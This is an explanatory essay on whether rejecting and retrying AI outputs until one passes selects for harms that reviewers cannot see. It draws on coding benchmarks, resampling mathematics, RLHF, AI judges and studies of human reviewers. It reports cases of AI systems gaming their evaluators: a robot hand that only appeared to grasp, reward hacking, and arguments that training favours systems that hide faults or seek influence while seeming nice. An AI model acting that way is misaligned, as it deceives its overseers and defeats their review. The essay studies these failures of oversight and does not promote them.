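# Does rejecting and retrying AI outputs select for harms the reviewer cannot see?

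## The reviewing loop and four versions of the question

People often supervise an AI system by rejecting outputs that look bad and asking for another attempt until one looks acceptable. Programmers do this with coding assistants, and AI developers run automated versions of this loop when they build and train models. The procedure removes faults that the reviewer can see. Some AI safety researchers argue that it also favours outputs, and over time whole systems, whose faults the reviewer cannot see.

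Suppose a shop owner asks an AI to write a program that lets customers look up their orders. The owner rejects the first version because it crashes on launch, and the second because it crashes when a customer logs in. The third runs and shows the right orders, so the owner puts it online. But it also reveals any customer's home address to anyone who edits the order number in the browser. The owner had tested the program with only one account and had no reason to notice.

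### Good, visibly faulty, and harmful in a hidden way

An AI output can be good, have a visible failure, or carry a hidden harm. A visible failure is a fault that the reviewer detects and rejects. A hidden harm is one that the reviewer could not have detected with the time, skill and information available. The reviewer is whoever or whatever accepts or rejects the output. This is usually a person, but much of the research instead uses an automated checker, such as a set of software tests or a second AI model acting as judge.

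Researchers have counted all three in code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI coding agents on 450 programming tasks based on 150 real security vulnerabilities. The instructions described what each program should do without mentioning security. Automated tests, hidden from the agents, then checked whether the program worked and whether it withstood a replayed attack. Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the programs worked, but even the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote a program that was both working and secure on only 25.1% of tasks. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, 24.7% of the programs were good, 10.9% were broken, and 64.4% worked but were vulnerable. If a user checked only whether each program worked and rejected the broken ones, 72% of the programs they accepted would be vulnerable. This is the hidden-harm share, the fraction of accepted outputs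 that carry a hidden harm. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar share on a different set of tasks, with exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the agent-written code that worked.

These shares are probably too high for ordinary software, since both teams chose places where real programs had gone wrong. Wu and colleagues' agents also made one attempt per task, with no rejections, so their numbers apply to the mix of outputs a reviewer would face before any retrying.

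Leaks like the shop owner's were the worst category. On tasks where the risk was exposing information, only 0.7% of attempts, one in 144, both worked and kept the data private. On tasks where the risk was a memory error, the success rate was 34.3%. Wu and colleagues argue that the gap arises because careful programmers guard against memory errors as part of writing good code, whereas nobody can tell from the code alone which data a shop should withhold.

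Whether a harm counts as hidden depends on who is looking. One of the agents, Kimi-K3, rebuilt a file-import service, wrote 33 checks of its own, and passed all 14 of the benchmark's functional tests. It failed all four security tests because the program would create any kind of object that an uploaded file named, which an attacker can exploit. This problem is hidden from someone who uploads only ordinary files, but visible to someone who has a malicious file and knows to try it. More time can also change which harms are hidden, though it takes experiments to find out what people actually overlook. False acceptances include every acceptance of a faulty output, even when the fault was not hidden and a less hurried reviewer would have caught it in the time allowed.

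### From a second draw to a different system

Reviewing loops differ in how much the system changes between attempts. In rejection sampling it does not change at all. The reviewer draws outputs from the same system until one passes, as if the shop owner had kept pressing a "regenerate" button and only chance made the third program different from the first. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies this loop with unit tests, small automatic checks of a program's behaviour, as the reviewer. The term "rejection sampling" comes from computational statistics, but AI developers often use it more broadly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, uses it for a method that then trains the model on the accepted outputs. The narrower sense, drawing until something passes, is more useful for distinguishing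 selection from training.

Best-of-n sampling also leaves the system unchanged. The reviewer, or a scoring model, rates n outputs and keeps the highest-rated one. A program in the first kind of loop only has to pass review, but here it has to beat every other candidate, so a larger n selects more strongly for whatever raises the rating. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing power on each answer, often rely on related techniques.

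If the shop owner pastes the crash message into the chat and asks for a fix, that is a retry with feedback. The model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, don't change. But its input now includes the rejected program and often the reason for the rejection, so the next attempt can respond to the objection.

Training on approvals makes the change last beyond the conversation. Developers collect reviewers' verdicts and adjust the model's parameters so that outputs like the approved ones become more likely for every later user. The simplest method is to train on the outputs that passed. Stroebl and colleagues point out that developers filter outputs this way to prepare training data for reasoning models. Outputs that the checker wrongly accepted can then become training examples.

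Finally, people can replace the system. A customer switches to another provider, or a developer scraps a model that did badly in testing and trains a new one. The new model may share nothing with the old one, but it still has to pass the same reviewer.

### Approval as a training signal

The best-known way to train on approvals is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model towards answers that score well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the approach up to modern neural networks, using simulated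 robots and Atari games. Contractors compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

The reward model therefore does most of the reviewing. It is typically a language model that developers have altered to output a single number, r, for each answer. Its training assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer i to answer j depends only on the difference between their scores:

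P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j)))

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An output that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The records contain only what people preferred. If the people comparing two programs never noticed that one of them leaked addresses, they did not count the leak against it, and the reward model gets no direct evidence that the leak should lower the program's score.

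Human approval and reward scores are both proxies, measures that people use for selection in place of true value. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF the usual symptom is overoptimization, in which the reward score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers rises for a time and then falls. Lambert considers this unavoidable as long as the reward comes from a learned model, and gives as examples long, confident answers that are no more helpful and rare words that a model repeats because a quirk in the scoring rewards them. Repeating a word for its score is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy without doing what its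 designers wanted to measure. It isn't a hidden harm, since anyone who reads the answer will see it, but the long, confident answer is closer to one.

### Four questions

The claim that rejecting and retrying selects for hidden harm can mean at least four things.

1. Is the hidden-harm share higher among accepted outputs than among all the outputs the system produces?
2. Does retrying deliver more hidden harm per task than rejecting the bad output and stopping there?
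3. Is the total cost, visible and hidden together, higher than it would be with no review?
4. Does the system itself become more prone to hidden harm?

Question 1 concerns a proportion, which can rise without anyone suffering more harm. Vulnerable programs made up 64% of everything GPT-5.6-Sol wrote and 72% of everything that worked. The model was the same in both calculations, and the percentage rose because removing the broken programs made the total smaller.

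Question 2 is about the number of harms per task, compared with a reviewer who gives up instead of retrying. If the shop owner had stopped after the second crash, there would have been no program and no leak. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a study of automated checkers, Iyengar (2026) splits the success of a retry loop into the chance that the checker accepts any output and the chance that an accepted output is correct. Retrying raises the chance that something gets accepted. It can therefore lead to more hidden harm even if the accepted outputs are no worse on average, because more tasks end with a delivery. People retry because more tasks also end with a good program.

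For question 3, the alternative to reviewing is to use whatever program comes first. In the example, that program crashes on launch, so the shop owner loses sales but leaks nothing. Over many such tasks, an owner who skips review will put all the broken programs online and some leaking ones too. Whether review helps depends on how bad a crash is compared with a leak and on how many of each review lets through, so a higher share of hidden harms isn't enough to show that review makes things worse.

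Question 4 is whether rejecting an output changes what the system will do next time. In rejection sampling and best-of-n the answer is no by definition, because the system stays the same. With feedback, a change can last as long as the rejection remains in the model's input. Training and replacement can produce a lasting change, and most published concerns are about them.

### Where the worry comes from

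OpenAI's research announcement *Learning from human preferences* (2017), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, gives an early example. A simulated robot hand was being trained to grasp an object, using people's judgements of its behaviour on video. Instead of taking hold of the object, the system learned to put the hand in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help the evaluators judge depth. They wrote that the method works only as well as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct, and that in some domains it can produce behaviour that tricks the evaluator.

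In some of the paper's runs of the video game Pong, the system learned only from comparisons collected at the start of training, made by a program that read the true game score in place of a human reviewer. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring any, so the rallies went on and on. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue throughout training. Fresh feedback helps when the reward model has misjudged something that the reviewer would judge correctly. But the robot hand fooled the reviewers themselves, so more comparisons from the same camera angle would have rewarded the same trick.

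Christiano took the argument much further in *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay about how advanced AI might go wrong. Its first part, "You get what you measure", rests on a difference between goals that trial and error can reach and goals that it can't. One can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and see which work, but there is no such test for helping Bob find out whether he should vote for her. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between easily measured goals and the rest, so that the police, for instance, would eventually raise people's reported sense of security by hiding their own failures. The second part concerns systems that seek influence, which would do well in training because that is a good way to gain influence. If people then hand more power to systems that "seem nice and straightforward", seeming nice becomes the best strategy for a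 system that seeks power. He did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems, and thought the argument applied equally to automatic training and to engineers tweaking a design by hand.

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) is about the reviewing loop itself. Most engineering proceeds by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors and make the program fail silently on others. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but the customers' experience slowly gets worse because nobody hears about the remaining problems. Wentworth argued that RLHF works the same way: it fixes some problems in the short term and makes the rest harder to see. The training will "select for places where humans systematically overlook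 problems", even if the system has no intention to deceive and isn't very capable. Wentworth's answer to question 4 is therefore yes, and he predicts that any early advantage under question 3 will shrink.

Wentworth also described a failure that involves no rejection. Someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, builds the first design, finds that it works as promised, and publishes the plans without thinking to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. The AI would have answered that question truthfully.

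## Resampling from an unchanged system until the reviewer accepts

Wentworth's prediction is about training, where rejections change the system. In rejection sampling, the system stays the same, so only selection can raise the share of hidden harm, and its effect is easy to calculate.

### Repeated draws on one task

Suppose that on some task 60% of a system's outputs are good, 35% have a visible failure and 5% have a hidden harm. A human reviewer who rejects every visible failure and accepts everything else will accept 65% of outputs. Hidden harms make up 5/65, or 7.7%, of the accepted outputs, up from 5% before review. Review lowers the total share of bad outputs from 40% to 7.7%, but the reviewer can't see any of the failures that remain.

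The 7.7% doesn't depend on how many outputs the reviewer rejects first. For the reviewer to accept a harmful output on the third attempt, the first two outputs must be visibly faulty and the third harmful, which has probability 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.05. The probability of accepting any output on the third attempt is 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.65. Dividing the first probability by the second leaves 0.05/0.65, or 7.7%, because the 0.35s cancel, as they do for any number of rejections.

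Resampling conditions on acceptance, so the accepted outputs have the same distribution as the system's ordinary outputs after removing those the reviewer would reject. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about mathematics, reaches the same result for solutions that pass an automated checker. Its formula for the chance that an accepted solution is wrong does not include the number of samples.

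A shop owner who accepts the tenth program after nine crashes runs the same risk of a leak as one who accepts the first program. This holds only if the programs are generated independently and the task, the system and the reviewer's standard stay the same. An owner who impatiently tests the tenth program less carefully has changed the standard.

### What retrying costs

The hidden-harm share stays the same from one attempt to the next, but the number of hidden harms per task depends on what the reviewer does after a rejection. The outcomes for 1,000 tasks of this kind are:

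| Policy | Good output | Visible failure | Hidden harm | No output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the first output without review | 600 | 350 | 50 | 0 |
| Reject a bad output and stop | 600 | 0 | 50 | 350 |
| Retry until an output passes | 923 | 0 | 77 | 0 |

A reviewer who rejects visibly faulty outputs and stops accepts a hidden harm on 5% of tasks. A reviewer who retries faces the same 5% chance on each attempt, but makes another attempt only if the last output was visibly faulty, which has a 35% chance. The total is therefore 5% × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + …) = 5%/0.65, or 7.7%. Most of the increase comes from the second attempt, which brings the figure to 6.75%, and a third brings it to 7.4%. Per 1,000 tasks, retrying until acceptance adds 27 hidden harms and 323 good outputs.

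Retrying until the reviewer accepts is worse than having no review if a hidden harm causes more than 13 times the loss of an unfiltered visible failure. Let V be the loss from a visible failure when nobody filters it out, and H the loss from a hidden harm. Over 1,000 tasks, the total loss is 350V + 50H without review and 77H with retries, so retrying is worse when 27H is greater than 350V. The threshold of 13 is the acceptance rate divided by the rate of hidden harm, 0.65/0.05, or equivalently one over the hidden-harm share of accepted outputs. A ratio of 13 isn't especially hard to reach. A crash on launch may take up an afternoon of the shop owner's time, and a leak of every customer's address could easily do much more damage than the loss of 13 afternoons.

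This comparison leaves out the value of the good outputs. If each is worth B, retrying does worse than no review only if H is greater than 13V + 12B, because retrying produces 323 extra good outputs along with the 27 extra harms. But once H is above 12B, an accepted output does more harm than good on average. So in this example, whenever retrying is worse than no review, not using the system for this task is better than either.

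The threshold falls as hidden harms become more common. Wu and colleagues found that 72% of GPT-5.6-Sol's working programs were vulnerable. If every task had the same mix of outputs, retrying until a program worked would be worse than using the first program if a vulnerability were at least 1.4 times as bad as a broken program, again leaving aside the value of good programs.

### When review raises hidden harm and when it lowers it

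The example makes two assumptions that need not hold: that no output has both kinds of fault, and that the reviewer never rejects a good output. A more general rule covers the other cases. Let A be the probability that the reviewer accepts a particular output, let x be the hidden harm it carries, and let E stand for the average over everything the system might produce. The average harm among accepted outputs is E[Ax]/E[A]. Subtracting the average harm among all outputs gives:

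change in average harm = E[Ax]/E[A] − E[x] = Cov(A, x) / E[A]

Here Cov(A, x), the covariance of acceptance with harm, equals E[Ax] − E[A]E[x], where E[A] is the acceptance rate. It is positive when more harmful outputs tend to pass review more often, and negative when they tend to pass less often. In the example, E[Ax] is 0.05 and E[A]E[x] is 0.65 × 0.05 = 0.0325, so the covariance is 0.0175. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 0.027, the rise from 5% to 7.7%.

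Evolutionary biologists know this rule as the selection term of Price's equation. *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) presented it as a mathematical treatment of selection in general, with genetics as one application. In the version given in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* (Frank, 1995), average fitness multiplied by the change in a trait's average equals the covariance of fitness with the trait. For a reviewing loop, an output's fitness is its chance of acceptance and the trait is its harm.

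The full Price equation has a second term, for differences between parents and their offspring. In resampling that term is zero, because the reviewer accepts an output exactly as the system produced it. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is an identity and not a prediction. It can't show by itself whether review raises hidden harm. That requires measuring whether harmful outputs pass more often than the others.

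Suppose instead that 20% of the visibly faulty programs in the example also leak addresses. Then 12% of all programs leak, which is the original 5% plus a fifth of the 35% that are visibly faulty. The reviewer rejects the crashing programs without knowing about their leaks, and the share of leaky programs falls from 12% overall to 7.7% of those accepted. The share would stay the same if visibly faulty programs leaked exactly as often as the ones that pass. If carelessness tends to produce several faults at once, rejecting programs with obvious faults also removes some hidden ones.

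There is some evidence that visible flaws in code tend to accompany hidden ones. Stroebl and colleagues instructed models to follow rules about naming, comments and the length of lines and functions. Programs with bugs that the basic tests missed broke these rules more often than correct programs did, in every model and on every measure they tried. A reviewer who rejected untidy code would probably have rejected some of the programs with hidden bugs too.

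Wrongly rejecting good outputs has the opposite effect. If the reviewer rejects a fifth of the good outputs in the original example, 48 good and 5 harmful outputs pass out of every 100, and the hidden-harm share rises from 7.7% to 9.4%. If the reviewer rejects half of them, it rises to 14.3%. These figures assume that the mistake affects only good outputs. A reviewer who randomly rejects a fifth of everything that looks fine will need more attempts, but the share will stay at 7.7%.

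The mistake does damage when the safe version looks worse than the harmful one. For example, a shop owner might reject a program as a nuisance because it makes customers log in again before it shows an address, even though the extra login makes it safer.

### A ceiling on success

Iyengar puts both kinds of error into a formula for the chance that a retry loop ends with a correct answer. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, the checker accepts a correct answer with probability τ, and it accepts a wrong answer with probability f. The chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted is a = τp. The chance that the checker accepts it, right or wrong, is s = τp + f(1 − p). After up to N attempts, the probability of success is:

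S(N) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the chance that an accepted answer is correct. The second is the chance that the checker accepts something within N attempts, which approaches 1 as N grows. Since a/s doesn't depend on N, the chance of success can't exceed a/s however many attempts are made. In the example, p is 0.6, τ is 1 and f is 5/40, because the checker accepts 5 of the 40 bad outputs in every 100. The chance of success is 60% after one attempt, 81% after two and 88% after three, and it never exceeds 92.3%.

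If correct answers are rare, the ceiling on the accuracy of accepted answers can be low even with a checker that seems good. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives an example in which 1% of proposed conclusions are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones. Only 47.6% of the accepted conclusions are correct, because wrong conclusions outnumber correct ones 99 to 1 among those proposed.

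Wrong rejections do the most damage when there is no second attempt. Iyengar analysed an AI agent's patches for 492 real software issues, with an AI judge as the reviewer. The agent's first patches resolved 32.5% of the issues when submitted without review. When the judge could reject a patch and the agent didn't try again, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches. As more attempts were allowed, it became worthwhile first to use the judge and then to make it stricter.

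### Why a run of rejections is a warning

The analysis so far applies to a single task, or to many tasks with the same mix of outputs. In practice the mix differs between tasks, so the reviewer can learn something from the number of rejections.

Suppose half of a reviewer's tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks, 90% of outputs are good, 9% are visibly faulty and 1% carry a hidden harm, so the reviewer accepts 91%. On hard tasks, 5% are good, 85% are visibly faulty and 10% carry a hidden harm, so the reviewer accepts 15%. The hidden-harm share is 1/91, or about 1%, for easy tasks and 10/15, or 67%, for hard ones. It stays at those values however many attempts a task takes. But the reviewer doesn't know which tasks are hard. For 1,000 tasks, the reviewer's experience looks like this:

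| Attempt | Tasks still open | Accepted outputs | Accepted with hidden harm | Hidden-harm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 530 | 55 | 10% |
| 2 | 470 | 105 | 43 | 41% |
| 3 | 365 | 58 | 36 | 62% |
| 4 | 307 | 46 | 31 | 66% |
| 5 | 261 | 39 | 26 | 67% |

The share rises because the easy tasks are usually accepted first. Nine in ten of the tasks still open after one rejection are hard, and after four rejections nearly all of them are. Rejecting outputs doesn't make the system worse, and an accepted output on a hard task is as likely to be harmful on the first attempt as on the fifth. A long run of rejections is only evidence that the task is hard. A reviewer who has rejected four outputs and finds the fifth acceptable should trust it much less than an output that passed on the first attempt.

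Retrying also adds far more hidden harms per good output than it did on the single task. If the reviewer stops after one attempt at each of the 1,000 tasks, the result is 475 good outputs and 55 hidden harms. Retrying until every task has an accepted output adds 186 good outputs and 284 hidden harms, bringing the totals to 661 and 339.

The mix of tasks also explains why it can make sense to stop retrying partway. On a single task, the odds of a good output against a harmful one are the same on every attempt. If attempts take no time or money and the first is worth making, so is the hundredth. With mixed tasks, the odds get worse with each attempt. The second attempt brings 62 good outputs and 43 harms, and the third 22 good outputs and 36 harms. A reviewer who counts one harm as cancelling one good output should stop after two attempts.

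Real benchmarks have this mixture. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct solution for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Results from a few attempts can therefore be a poor guide to results from many. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that resampling's performance with a lot of computing power generally cannot be predicted from its performance with a little, and that the same is true of choosing the highest-scoring candidate.

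A model by Stroebl and colleagues gives numbers close to those in the table. They classed 58% of the programming exercises as easy and the rest as hard. Llama 3.1 8B solved the easy ones 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The checker in their model accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With those values, 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% on the second and 62% on the fifth.

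Rejections are a warning only if tasks with many rejections also have a high hidden-harm share. Those tasks might just have a strict reviewer. A proof checker may reject a thousand attempts before accepting one, and those rejections don't make the accepted proof more doubtful. However, the proof establishes only the formal statement that someone wrote down, which may not be the one they had in mind. Iyengar also found that the AI judge of software patches was more lenient on easy issues than on hard ones, which makes the rise less steep than it would be if the judge were equally lenient on both.

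### Experiments with unit tests as the reviewer

Stroebl and colleagues (ICLR 2026) measured these effects on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. The reviewer was the set of unit tests that came with each exercise. To find out which accepted programs were correct, the researchers tested them with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions with many additional tests. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones counted as a false acceptance.

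One exercise asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, an early code model, wrote a one-line program that did this but also converted every number to a whole number, so 2.5 would become 2. The program passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Someone reading the line might well have spotted the problem, so these tests can miss bugs that a person would catch. Other accepted programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. The researchers point out that the exercises are often vague about unusual inputs, so some of these "wrong" programs are arguably different readings of the task.

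For each model, the researchers generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise, then calculated how often a program that passed the original tests was correct. This is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited attempts. The limit was lower for weaker models, and for some it was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no amount of retrying could have brought them level with GPT-4o.

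The researchers then scored each correct program as 1 and gave each false acceptance a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. If nothing passed within the permitted number of attempts, the score was 0. They shuffled the order of the stored programs 1,000 times and averaged the results. False acceptances became more common on later attempts. The researchers attributed this to the mix of tasks, because most exercises were either very easy or very hard for a given model, and the easy ones were passed within a few attempts, leaving mostly hard ones.

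With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted, even though extra attempts were free. At high enough penalties, the best number of attempts was zero, so a user would have done better not to ask the model.

False acceptances rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models. Many more attempts were therefore worthwhile with those models when mistakes did little harm. The researchers couldn't find a reason for the difference. The gap between weak and strong models came mostly from exercises with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval exercises they analysed, more than a tenth of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

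The paper's experiments cover only short coding exercises with tests written by people, and the tests never rejected a correct program. The researchers didn't check whether the models had seen the exercises in training, and they didn't try asking for more varied attempts or improving a program after it passed. They offer no evidence about which cost ratio applies to any real use. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would find far fewer of these exercises hard. The best limit of five attempts was therefore found only for those models and tests, but the argument that easy tasks leave first applies wherever tasks differ in difficulty.

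*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows that when most tasks are beyond the system, even a checker that accepts few wrong outputs can end up accepting more wrong outputs than correct ones. Bae replayed stored attempts by Llama-3-8B at problems from programming competitions, with a simulated checker that made random mistakes. The model had an average of 16 attempts per problem, and attempts left over from solved problems went to unsolved ones. With a perfect checker, the model solved 5.6% of the problems. When the checker accepted 1% of wrong programs, 5.8% of the problems ended with a correct program and 16.6% with a wrong one. When it accepted 5% of wrong programs, the figures were 5.1% and 78.5%.

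If the model cannot solve a problem, a checker that catches 95% of wrong programs still has a 5% chance of accepting each attempt, and a 56% chance of accepting at least one of 16. Wrong rejections did far less damage in Bae's replays. When the checker rejected a fifth of the correct programs and accepted no wrong ones, the model still solved 5.1% of the problems.

Bae's checker was equally likely to make a mistake on any problem, but real checkers make more mistakes on some problems than on others. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for the same set of competition problems through the problems' public tests. On most problems the tests accepted no wrong programs, but on a few they accepted many. Retrying on a problem the system can't solve is therefore harmless if that problem's tests are thorough. Bae's figures of 16.6% and 78.5% best describe a reviewer whose lapses are spread evenly across problems,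 as those of a tired person or an erratic AI judge might be.

### Stronger models make fewer mistakes, and the tests miss more of them

"False positive rate" has two meanings in this research, and confusing them can make the findings seem to conflict. One is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 7.7% in the first example. Stroebl and colleagues found that this share is higher for weaker models. The other is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, which in the example is 5 out of 40, or 12.5%. Iyengar found that this rate is higher for stronger models. Across 17 models on HumanEval, it ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

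Both results can be true at once. A weak model might be right 10% of the time, with 2% of its wrong answers passing the tests. Out of 100 attempts, 10 correct answers and about 2 wrong ones pass, so roughly 15% of the accepted answers are wrong. A strong model might be right 90% of the time, with 30% of its wrong answers passing. Out of 100 attempts, 90 correct answers and 3 wrong ones pass, so about 3% of the accepted answers are wrong. The strong model's mistakes are much harder to catch, but its accepted answers are still safer because it makes so few mistakes.

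A reviewer who keeps the same tests while the models improve can therefore expect to catch a smaller fraction of the remaining mistakes. Iyengar found that the problem was easier to fix for reward models, which, unlike unit tests, give scores with a pass mark that can be reset. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from the stronger of two Llama models more often than those from the weaker one. After Iyengar reset the pass mark for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is what one would expect by chance.

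### Judges with the same blind spots

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checking one answer many times from resampling, which draws many different answers. Taking a majority vote over repeated checks makes the verdict more reliable if the checks are independent and each is more likely than not to be right. Resampling gives a fallible checker more chances to accept a wrong answer. The paper adds that when the checker is a trained AI judge, repeated agreement doesn't show that the judge is sound.

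Iyengar tested how independent such judges are, using stored verdicts from eight AI judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model gave 11,015 wrong answers. A third of these passed at least six of the eight judges. On average a judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, so if the judges had made their mistakes independently, six or more would have accepted the same wrong answer only about 15% of the time. Many of the wrong answers must have had features that misled most of the judges.

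Collecting more verdicts then helps very little. Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such verdicts. Under the majority vote, the share of correct MATH-500 answers that passed rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, but the share of wrong answers that passed also rose, from 50.7% to 53.4%. The chance of ending up with a correct answer hardly changed.

Iyengar's general condition is that extra verdicts lower the ceiling on success if they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. This happened on 61% of the MATH-500 problems. A majority vote amplifies the verdict that most judges already give, and on these problems most of them accepted the wrong answer.

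Asking the same judges repeatedly did help on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Using nine verdicts instead of one cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised the acceptance of correct ones. With 64 candidate answers per question, the chance of ending up with a correct one rose by 4.8 percentage points. The same panel was nearly useless on the other set of questions, and a user could tell the two cases apart only by testing the judges on questions with known answers.

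## What human reviewers miss

The calculations so far assume an ideal reviewer who rejects every crash and never gets tired. Applying them to real people requires knowing how often they accept harmful outputs and how often they accept everything else. Even a reviewer who accepts 30% of harmful outputs makes harm rarer among accepted outputs if they accept 80% of the others.

Many experiments measure only the first number. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where a radiologist who passes a scan as normal is in much the same position as a reviewer who accepts an output.

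### Rare faults

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first tested this in the laboratory. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The same thing seems to happen to experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 extra mammograms into the ordinary workload of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Half of the extra scans showed cancer, but only about 1% of all the scans the radiologists read in that period did. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 scans in one sitting, knowing it was a study, they missed 12%.

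In the same experiment, the radiologists raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy scans in the clinic and 27% in the study session, a difference that could be chance. In the clinic, they therefore passed 30% of the cancers and 80% of the healthy scans. In ordinary screening, about 0.3% of scans show cancer. Among scans passed as normal, that share would fall to 0.11% at the clinic's error rates and 0.05% at the study session's. Rarity made the radiologists miss a larger share of cancers, but they still passed a much smaller share of cancers than of healthy scans.

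The study session also differed from a clinic in that the radiologists' decisions affected no patients. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, isolated the effect of expectation. They ran contests in which 290 users of a medical labelling app sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. A fifth of the pictures that needed labels showed cancerous cells. The contests also included pictures with known answers, which were used to give feedback. When a fifth of the feedback pictures were cancerous, users missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the normal ones. When half of the feedback pictures were cancerous, users missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms, although the pictures that needed labels had not changed.

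Adding reviewers doesn't always help. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous, and missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, for the same reason that voting barely helped the AI judges on mathematics problems.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that people often see the target but respond too quickly, and found that people catch many of these mistakes if they can correct their last answer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches with common and rare targets and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. Haste probably can't explain every miss, because users of the labelling app could take as long as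 they liked over each picture.

One kind of fault can be rare even when faults in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Someone reviewing AI-written programs may face the same problem. If crashes turn up every day and leaks once a year, finding many crashes doesn't show that the reviewer would notice a leak.

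If faults become rarer as AI systems improve, people will probably miss a larger fraction of them, just as unit tests miss a larger fraction of faults when the model is stronger. Fewer faults may still get through in total.

### Narrow attention

A person can also look straight at a problem and not notice it, because they are looking for something else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of studies on this effect, describes the best-known medical demonstration, by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe. They had 24 radiologists search five sets of chest scans for the small lumps that can indicate lung cancer. In the last set, they had inserted a picture of a gorilla many times larger than a typical lump. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it, though eye tracking showed that most of them had looked right at it.

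One could argue that a radiologist is right to ignore a gorilla in a lung scan because it is harmless. Robson and Tangen (2023) take that view in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*. They hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional fingerprint analysts missed the large version more often than novices did. They interpret this as a result of expertise, since experts learn to filter out what doesn't matter to the task.

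But the filter can also remove things that matter. *Missed and Detected Incidental Breast Cancers on Contrast Enhanced Chest CT* examined chest scans of patients who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. The cancer was visible in 84 cases, but the original radiologists had reported only 35.7% of them. Three radiologists who reread the scans, knowing about the diagnosis, reached accuracies between 81% and 90%. Hindsight must explain part of the improvement, and smaller and fainter cancers were the most likely to go unreported. Still, most of the information was already in the original images.

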